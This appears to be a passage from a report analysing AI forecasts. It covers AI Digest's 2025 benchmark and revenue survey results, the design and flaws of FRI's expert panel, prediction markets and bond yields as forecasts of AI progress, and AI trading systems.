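| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
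| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

### What o3 did to the forecasts

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 percent, was almost exactly right, but it combined one group of forecasts that was far too low with a larger group that was somewhat too high. On 20 December 2024, halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2 percent. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard had already answered. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10 percent, which o3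 had passed a year early. People who answered after the announcement had a median of about 50 percent, roughly 10 points too high. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, the overall median would probably have been close to 10 percent, about 30 points too low.

Forecasts made with more information were not always more accurate. In May 2025 Epoch's analysis predicted that the FrontierMath score would end the year clearly above 50 percent, which was less accurate than the median forecast made months earlier. This was partly because OpenAI had measured o3's 24 percent score itself, while Epoch's own tests, which decided the outcome, never gave o3 more than 18.7 percent.

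The starting values that respondents saw explain some of the other errors. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45 percent would have produced a forecast of 72 percent and halved the 20-point error. Many respondents also reasoned, wrongly, that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny.

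The starting value for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high. It was o3's 71.7 percent, the best of five attempts at each problem, but AI Digest's rules accepted only single attempts. The best eligible score in December was 62 percent. Some respondents reasoned that a benchmark already at 72 percent would soon be close to its ceiling, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

Two of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable. Epoch first recorded the outcome as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecast's error.

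### Short timelines, long timelines and stated uncertainty

Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average score on the five benchmarks (higher is better) was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. With a p-value of 0.39, the difference could easily be due to chance.

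The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that since the group was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, a naive reading would be that the world is on track for 2030. By the same reasoning, the accuracy of the half who expected it later would show that the world is on track for a later date. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for multi-decade timelines.

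Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77 percent) contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent that respondents intended. This is much better than the Hypermind forecasts of 2021, but it covers only seven outcomes, five of which depend on the same progress in language models. Only a little over a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones.

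### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The three companies' annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of this error may come from AI Digest's starting value of $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion.

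If respondents took $4.7 billion as the level at the end of 2024, a forecast of $16 billion means that they expected 3.4-fold growth. Actual growth was 4.75-fold. The error then splits into two factors,

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{4.75}{3.4} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40,$$

so the outdated baseline and the unexpected growth contributed about equally.

But AI Digest had dated the OpenAI figure, and respondents who noticed the date would have allowed for sixteen months of growth instead of twelve. In that case, a forecast of $16 billion implies growth of about 2.6-fold a year, and using the correct baseline would have raised the forecast only to about $17 billion. Epoch found that many of the written explanations assumed growth of two- to threefold a year, which fits this reading better. Even threefold growth from the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion. Underestimating growth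 therefore caused at least half of the error, and probably most of it.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have done better. AI Digest's background notes put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion eight months later. Another sixteen months at that growth rate gives $18.2 billion. Anthropic's had gone from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate gives $6.3 billion. The two add up to about $24.5 billion, using only figures that respondents could see. The notes also mentioned that OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025. To earn that much while growing steadily from an annualized $5.5 billion, OpenAI would have to end the year at about $21 billion. The median respondent's forecast for three companies combined was lower than that.

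People who were very bullish about AI's abilities seem not to have believed that revenue could keep growing threefold or more. OpenAI finished the year at about $20 billion, close to its trend. The larger surprise was the roughly $10 billion from the other two companies. Anthropic's growth continued into 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, alone passed $2.5 billion a year in 2026, nearly three times what the whole company had been earning at the end of 2024.

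### Risk ratings and public concern

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40 percent for persuasion. The first three increases count as having happened. The persuasion forecast can't be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that area.

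The average Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time. Without the weapons question, the average is 0.14, which is a good score. In its interim report, AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the rating system in April 2025. Epoch later counted it as a "yes" in its analysis because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard.

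A forecast of no change in public concern would have been more accurate than the median forecast. The share of Americans who named technology as the most important problem rose from under 0.5 percent to 0.625 percent, while the median respondent had expected it to at least quadruple. Respondents who thought about AI every day may have assumed that others would soon do the same. The few who forecast a share above 5 percent expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

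### The 2026 round

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again, closing it on 25 January 2026. The new questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. Most can't be settled until the year is over.

One question is how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The question's rule, as quoted on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, is to fit a trend to the leading models as of 31 December. If METR changes its tasks, the new set counts only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, which the organisers may have to decide after METR's November update. In March, Manifold's traders gave slightly better than even odds to a doubling time below four months.

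Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon at 50 percent success was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Less than two months after making her forecasts for software engineering, she called them much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). However, she expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to be 169 at the end of 2026, and at the growth rate measured in August it would reach about 167, slightly below her forecast.

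### How LEAP works

LEAP differs from AI Digest's survey in almost every part of its design. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. FRI chose them by criteria such as citations, conference papers and employer, and also accepted recommendations. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

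The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sends out five or six questions roughly once a month, though in practice a little less often, and plans to continue until 2028. The ninth wave, described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ended in June 2026, a year after the launch. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, which FRI measures with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

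Few of the people FRI hoped to survey took part. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on its list, 57 completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of the experts who answered but 14 percent of those on the original list, while employees of leading AI companies made up 8 percent of those who answered but 18 percent of the list. Murphy and colleagues give more weight to under-represented groups so that the sample matches the list, and report that this hardly changes the results. However, weighting can't correct for differences within a group, and the few employees of leading companies who agreed to answer monthly surveys may not think like their colleagues.

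For most quantities, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the headline figure is the median of the 50th percentiles. To show the full spread, Murphy and colleagues also fit a distribution to each expert's answers and mix the distributions together. The variance of the mixture has two parts,

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of their means}.$$

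If one expert expects 20 percent and another 40, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average variance of their forecasts and the variance between their means are both 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. The LEAP answers divide almost the same way, 49 to 51. The mixture of the experts' distributions represents the panel's opinions fairly but is not necessarily a good forecast, because mixing well-calibrated distributions produces one that is not well calibrated.

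### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

In the first wave, in mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best score was 19 percent when FRI wrote the question and 40.7 percent by the end of 2025, so AI had made almost two-fifths of the expected gain in about an eighth of the time. The remaining problems are harder, but not so much harder that 2030 looks too early for a score of 75 percent.

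The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The question counts the best score on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so later results cannot lower this figure. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low before the year began, and the 2030 forecast had already been met.

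The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commented below FRI's post that the set contained only 15 problems. The best systems before GPT-5.2 had solved one each, a forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A system with a true success rate of 14 percent has about a 5 percent chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten such systems tried and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39 percent. Results on the same problems are not independent, so the real chance is lower. Even so, forecasters should have allowed for the fact that a record on a small and changing test tends to exceed what any single system can reliably do.

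In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which is much shorter than the one at 50 percent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

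The experts' figure matches an extrapolation from 1.5 hours using the old seven-month doubling time. Using the newer estimate of 131 days from the same starting point gives 5.8 hours. Starting from the Mythos result instead, the seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours by the end of December, and the 131-day doubling time gives about 11. The leading systems have improved considerably since May, so the year-end record will almost certainly be above all three medians.

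Panellists also forecast when the same time horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply very different growth rates. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, slightly over one doubling, within eight months, but allowed up to four years for it to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, which is also slightly over one doubling. As in the XPT, the questionnaire did not require consistent answers. At METR's recent rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in November 2026, and even at the seven-month rate it would do so in February 2027.

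### When AI would match the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, respondents forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. When FRI updated the benchmark in October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to its *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

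By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the first named system to do so. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment had reported that the superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on those questions.

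It is unclear whether the milestone has been reached, because the result was a tie rather than a win. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so the test did not reject equal accuracy, but such a test can also miss a real difference. If the milestone was reached in July 2026, the superforecasters' date was about two years too late and the experts' about four. If an AI must be clearly better, all three forecasts are still unresolved.

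Before any system had caught up with the superforecasters, LEAP panellists objected to comparing new systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024. One panellist also pointed out that systems are tested every two weeks, so a system may eventually pass the mark by luck. Some who gave early dates thought passing it would mean little, so their forecasts are judgments about the benchmark as much as about AI.

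Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that a high rank on ForecastBench's market questions is poor evidence of independent judgment, because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Of the 527 forecasters that had taken part by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, so an entrant that repeated it would have outscored most of the field. None beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly complains that an AI anchored to the market will move whenever the market overreacts.

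Head-to-head contests don't rely on old human forecasts. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions in the first half of 2026, and the systems could not see the professionals' answers. The professionals still won. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, which would replace the extrapolation from 2024 with a direct comparison. Until that comparison is available, "close to parity" seems a fair description, and even near-parity has come much sooner than the median LEAP expert expected.

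### A question about other people's answers

LEAP's most quoted early result was wrong as first reported. In the first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI in 2030. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability that expert gave the scenario.

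The two numbers can differ widely. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would recognise it if it came, and *b* the share that would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The expected share is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b .$$

Knowing *s* alone isn't enough to calculate *p*. If *a* is 80 percent and *b* is 15 percent, an answer of 23 percent means that *p* is about 12 percent. If *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 5 percent, the same answer means that *p* is about 33 percent. An expert who is certain that rapid progress won't happen could also answer 23 percent, if they think many colleagues are easily impressed.

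Bouchard (2025) raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* within days of the report's publication. After further discussion, FRI changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the 23 percent still averages answers to two different readings of the question, because at least one panellist said that he had answered as if it were about a probability. Others probably did the same, since the question came with several pages of scenarios to read.

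FRI sensibly chose this wording because people in 2030 will disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Its later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the eighth wave, can also be scored by counting votes. Panellists gave the probability that *more than half* of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 percent. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, which is often quoted without the assumption. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen before 2100 moves the date to about 2057.

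Another flaw was that the scenarios included no option below "slow". The first version of the paper described slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities, but in the slow scenario that panellists read, AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less than that had to choose "slow", so the 28 percent who were expected to pick it can't be read as a forecast of stagnation.

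### Why LEAP was overtaken so soon

AI Digest's enthusiasts expected faster progress than LEAP's more eminent experts. Half of the enthusiasts forecast human-level machine intelligence by 2030, about 20 years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI. But their earlier dates don't show that the enthusiasts understood AI better, because within AI Digest's survey, people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. That comparison is weak evidence about people who expect human-level machine intelligence in 2050 or later, because nine in ten respondents expected it by 2040.

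Timing explains more. Two-thirds of AI Digest's respondents answered after o3's results had shown how fast scores could rise. LEAP's experts answered the LiveCodeBench Pro question just before news of GPT-5.2's score, and most of those asked about METR's time horizon probably answered before the Mythos result. The AI Digest respondents who answered before o3's results also lacked important news, and their FrontierMath forecast failed in the same way. Since they were the same sort of people as those who answered a few weeks later, the news explains the difference between the two groups' forecasts.

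Early scoring also makes LEAP look worse. Before the deadline, a new record can show that a benchmark forecast was too low, but nothing can yet show that one was too high. Epoch judged AI Digest's forecasts at the end of 2025, when the SWE-bench Verified forecast could count as an overestimate. Early scoring can't fully explain the difference, though, because AI Digest's interim report, about four months into the year, listed no published score above the overall median forecast on any of its five benchmarks, whereas LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was passed within a few weeks.

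The panel's professional mix does not seem to be the cause, since Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The choice of benchmark may matter more. AI companies report SWE-bench Verified scores in their announcements and work to improve them, so the benchmark's recent trend was easy to find and likely to continue. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) had 15 problems and almost no history, and the median expert seems to have assumed that a test nearly every system failed would stay hard for years.

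LEAP could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same panellists about the same benchmark and deadline in several waves. So far FRI has repeated a broader question, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups.

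## Prediction markets on AI

Traders in a prediction market can respond to news at once, while LEAP's panellists have to wait for the next round. Whether the new price is a good estimate of the probability depends on who trades, how much they stake and how long they must wait for their money.

### From a price to a probability

Holders of a "yes" contract receive $1 if the event happens, and holders of "no" receive $1 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability *q* and buys "yes" at a price *p* expects a profit per contract of

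$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p,$$

so it pays to buy "yes" below *q* and "no" above it.

The resulting price is a kind of average belief that gives more weight to people who stake more. Suppose one trader has $900 and gives a milestone a 20 percent chance, while another has $100 and gives it 70 percent. If both bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of cautious betting, the price settles at 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 cents. The average in a survey of the same two people would be 45 percent. The market's weighting helps if the people with the most money at stake are also the best informed.

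Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, matches buyers and sellers at prices from 1 to 99 cents. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Both use real money. Manifold uses play money called mana, and also offered a version with cash prizes until early 2025. Metaculus has no trading, and its users compete for points and sometimes prizes.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019) cites earlier studies in which play-money markets were as accurate as real-money ones. Manifold, a play-money market, claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability.

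### The FrontierMath market

Manifold copied AI Digest's survey question about the best FrontierMath score of 2025. The highest range in its first market was 30 to 100 percent, and after o3's results traders gave that range an 89 percent chance. Because this left little to forecast, Manifold opened a second market with finer ranges, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

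| Best score | Price on 12 February 2025 | Price in late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The February prices come from the cash-prize version, which had 14 traders when Manifold shut it down and paid everyone at the odds at the time. The October prices come from the play-money version, which had 113 traders.

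On 11 December OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, with a score of 40.3 percent. AI Digest's final figure was 40.7, so the correct range was 40 to 45 percent. Traders had given that range a 12 percent chance in February and 9 percent in October, while spreading the probability evenly over the six ranges would have given it 17 percent. This comparison slightly favors the even spread, because Manifold had drawn three narrow ranges between 35 and 50 percent, but the market also did worse on a score that gives credit for near misses. That score, which adds up the Brier scores for the five boundaries between ranges, as the CRPS does for deadlines, was 1.05 for the market in February, 0.90 in October and 0.53 for the even spread (lower is better).

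The February prices imply a median of about 56 percent. The survey's median was 40 percent, and even the median among respondents who already knew about o3, about 50 percent, was closer to the actual result than the market's. On Metaculus, an early median from 15 forecasters was 65.7 percent, and a later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4 percent.

By October the traders were erring in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that the best single run it had seen scored 29 percent, although models had collectively solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. With ten weeks left, it seemed sensible to forecast no change.

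A related Manifold market shows the same drift. In *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, the chance of a score of at least 40 percent fell from 73 percent in July to 55 percent in early December, days before GPT-5.2 appeared. The Brier score for that threshold worsened from 0.07 to 0.20. The traders' forecasts may still have been reasonable. When a milestone can arrive on any day, each month without it lowers the chance that it will arrive in time, so a good forecast should fall too. If the milestone then arrives just before the deadline, the latest forecasts score worst.

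The market was also small enough for one trader to influence the price. A trader with what he called a "vague intuition" about a year-end OpenAI model offered to bet 5,000 mana against one of the ranges, apparently the lowest, at 60 percent. Total trading was about 140,000 mana. Other traders would have had to take the whole bet before that price could rise above 60 percent.

Much of the traders' debate was about whose scores counted. OpenAI had reported 32 percent for o3-mini, using its own software around the model, and one trader complained that this was more than double Epoch's result. Manifold had already paid out on the first market based on OpenAI's figure, and traders wondered whether it would have to reverse that decision if AI Digest disagreed.

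AI Digest's rules also excluded any system that cost more to run than paying people to reach the same score. OpenAI had not said how much it spent to reach o3's score of 25 percent. When a trader asked how the question would resolve if the year ended immediately, Lifland estimated how cost rose with score for o3 and for human mathematicians, then looked for the score at which the two costs were equal. His first answer was 16 percent, and he changed it to 24 percent after revising his guess about OpenAI's spending. Some of the ranges that people were betting on were only five points wide, which is less than the size of that revision.

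Such disputes also occur in markets that use real money. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes how Kalshi and Polymarket have settled contracts on the same event differently.

### Monthly contracts on the leading model

Polymarket's traders also bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of each month. The ranking comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The April 2026 contracts used the ranking with "style control" on, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting that can win votes without better content. On the last day of that month, one account bought "no" on Google at 99.8 cents to gain 0.2 cents, which makes sense only if the outcome is nearly certain and the payout is due very soon.

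These contracts have a short lead time, are settled by a public rule, and produce a new result every month. But they concern how companies rank against each other, so a company can take first place because its rival delayed a release. The natural baseline is that the current leader will stay ahead.

Published data on volume and calibration don't separate AI contracts from other technology contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket up to March 2026. All technology contracts attracted $260 million, or 1.1 percent of the money buyers paid. That is about $60,000 per contract, compared with $225,000 in politics. Sport made up nearly two-thirds of the trading on Kalshi and Polymarket combined in April 2026.

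The study tested for the *favourite–longshot bias*, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Across all subjects, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, though the confidence interval includes zero. The loss was 6 cents when every contract had equal weight, but buyers gained 4 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and the events were weighted equally. The result for technology also depends on the weighting, so these data can't be used to reliably correct AI prices.

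Lead time and subject matter as well. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated the true probability *P* behind a price *p* by fitting

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to millions of trades. If *a* is near zero, a slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month before. At that lead time it was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment. Ignoring *a*, a price of 20 cents then means a probability of about 8 percent in politics and 21 percent in entertainment. Le has no separate category for AI, so nobody can look up which correction to use.

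### Contracts that pay years from now

A dollar guaranteed in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about $0.855, to someone who can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A trader who is 95 percent sure of a milestone should therefore pay at most 0.95 × 0.855, or $0.81, for "yes". The same trader would pay at most $0.04 for "no", so betting against the milestone is worthwhile only if the "yes" price exceeds $0.96. The trader has no reason to buy either side when "yes" is priced between $0.81 and $0.96.

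| Trader's belief | No interest on positions | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81–96 cents | 93–95 cents |
| 50% | 43–57 cents | 49–51 cents |
| 5% | 4–19 cents | 5–7 cents |

The table gives the "yes" prices at which a trader with each belief would stay out of a four-year contract. The last column assumes that the price stays steady, since platforms calculate interest on a position's current value. Without interest, an enthusiast can keep a contract's price at 18 cents even if everyone else thinks the event has a 5 percent chance, because betting against it would earn them less than a savings account. This is a reason to be particularly wary of long-dated contracts on unlikely AI milestones. Discounting can't explain all the compression that Le found, though, because it has very little effect over a few months.

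Some platforms now pay interest on open positions:

- **Kalshi** pays 3.5 percent a year on cash and positions in all its markets, if a US customer's average balance is at least $250. The rate was 4.05 percent when the scheme began.
- **Polymarket** pays 4 percent, but as of March 2026 only on a list of political contracts, such as the 2028 presidential election. The list had no contracts on AI.
- **Interactive Brokers** paid 3.13 percent on its forecast contracts in July 2026.

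A dollar may be worth less to the winner of a bet on transformative AI, a problem peculiar to this subject that interest doesn't solve. Someone who correctly bets on an economic boom collects when almost everyone is richer, and nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Even patient traders may therefore pay less for such contracts than their beliefs would suggest.

### Bond yields as a forecast

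Government bonds involve the same trade-off between money now and money later, and far more people trade them. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that bond yields therefore contain a forecast of transformative AI. People who expect to become much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If either belief were common, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

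The argument rests on a standard equation,

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + h,$$

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. Take ρ as 1 percent, γ as 1 and *h* as zero. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 10 percent after ten years, the rate would then be 11 percent, and a 30-year bond would yield 8.3 percent today.

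Yields would rise much less if investors were unsure that boom would happen. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the 30-year yield would be 4.7 percent. At a 10 percent chance it would be 3.3 percent, only 0.3 points above normal, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can move yields by that much. Low yields are therefore decent evidence that investors don't think an imminent boom is nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 2 percent or a 10 percent chance.

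The argument also depends on investors understanding AI and acting on their beliefs. Those who expect a boom could bet against long-term bonds, but they might have to wait years for other investors to agree, and would be paid when they needed the money least. They may also doubt that they will share in the growth. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. But heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if transformative AI never comes.

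*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how US yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple equation, that means lower expected growth or less fear of extinction, which is an odd response to better AI. The fall could equally mean that the equation leaves out too much, such as extra saving by worried people.

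### Markets against simple models

Real money and fast reactions don't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with very simple statistical models on thousands of American football and baseball games and 97 films. The football model started from the home team's usual 58 percent chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates.

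| Typical error | Market | Simple model | Crude baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final point difference | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The crude baseline used only home advantage for football and average takings for films. The film model added the number of cinema screens and web searches. Markets beat the simple models by 3 percent in football and 6 percent in films, and in baseball the two performed equally well to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues concluded that markets' advantage is often too small to matter in business or policy, but that markets may still be useful for their speed. In the 1990s, for example, the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference.

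Scott Alexander disputed this reading in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In football, knowing how good the two teams are reduces the error by 0.8 points, and using a market reduces it by another 0.4. The market adds half as much as the most obvious facts about the game, which looks like a substantial gain. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable. On Metaculus' questions, which are mostly about world politics, professional forecasters improve on a 50 percent guess by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the best margin in the football data.

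Alexander is persuasive about sport but less so about films. He suggests that a 6 percent gain on a logarithmic scale is better than it sounds, but reducing the error from 0.69 to 0.65 means missing by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 2.0, a difference hardly any film studio would notice.

AI milestones don't closely resemble either case. A new benchmark may have only three or four scores to extrapolate from, while a football model can learn from thousands of past games. Markets can add more when past data is this limited, provided some traders have information that the trend doesn't reflect. Employees of AI companies often do, since they see scores before release. Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for other traders but makes prices more accurate. It could still harm a small market if outsiders keep losing and stop trading.

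### AI traders

In 2026 some of the best-informed traders were AI systems, which usually consist of a leading language model and software that guides it through a long search for evidence. The start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling its money about every two weeks, which is possible only if many prices are wrong.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out its value, and can then bet perhaps a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of contracts a week, which explains part of its advantage. When Alexander asked whether Preseen could repeat the feat, its founder said no, because its system had already taken the easy profits and competitors had similar systems.

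AI systems have been catching up with human forecasters in tournaments too. Humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, and Preseen's AI system came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of an AI winning the summer cup at 15 percent, but AI systems finished first and second in early September.

Obscure AI contracts, which few people study, should benefit from AI traders that can research every contract. The gain may be limited where the rules are ambiguous, since better research can't reveal how an organiser will interpret them. Many of these traders run on the same few language models and may make the same mistakes. A price that depends mainly on them is close to an aggregated forecast from a small group of AI models, however many accounts are trading.

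## Forecasting the use of AI at work and on the road

The prediction-market contracts above cover benchmark scores and company rankings, mostly with deadlines of a year or less. Forecasts of how many people and firms will use AI by 2030 come mainly from surveys and curves fitted to past adoption. Both depend on how AI use is defined, and recent US estimates range from a few percent to 78 percent.

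### What counts as using AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The latest share using AI is 25 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Every firm counts equally, so the share mostly reflects very small firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18 percent for the months around December 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

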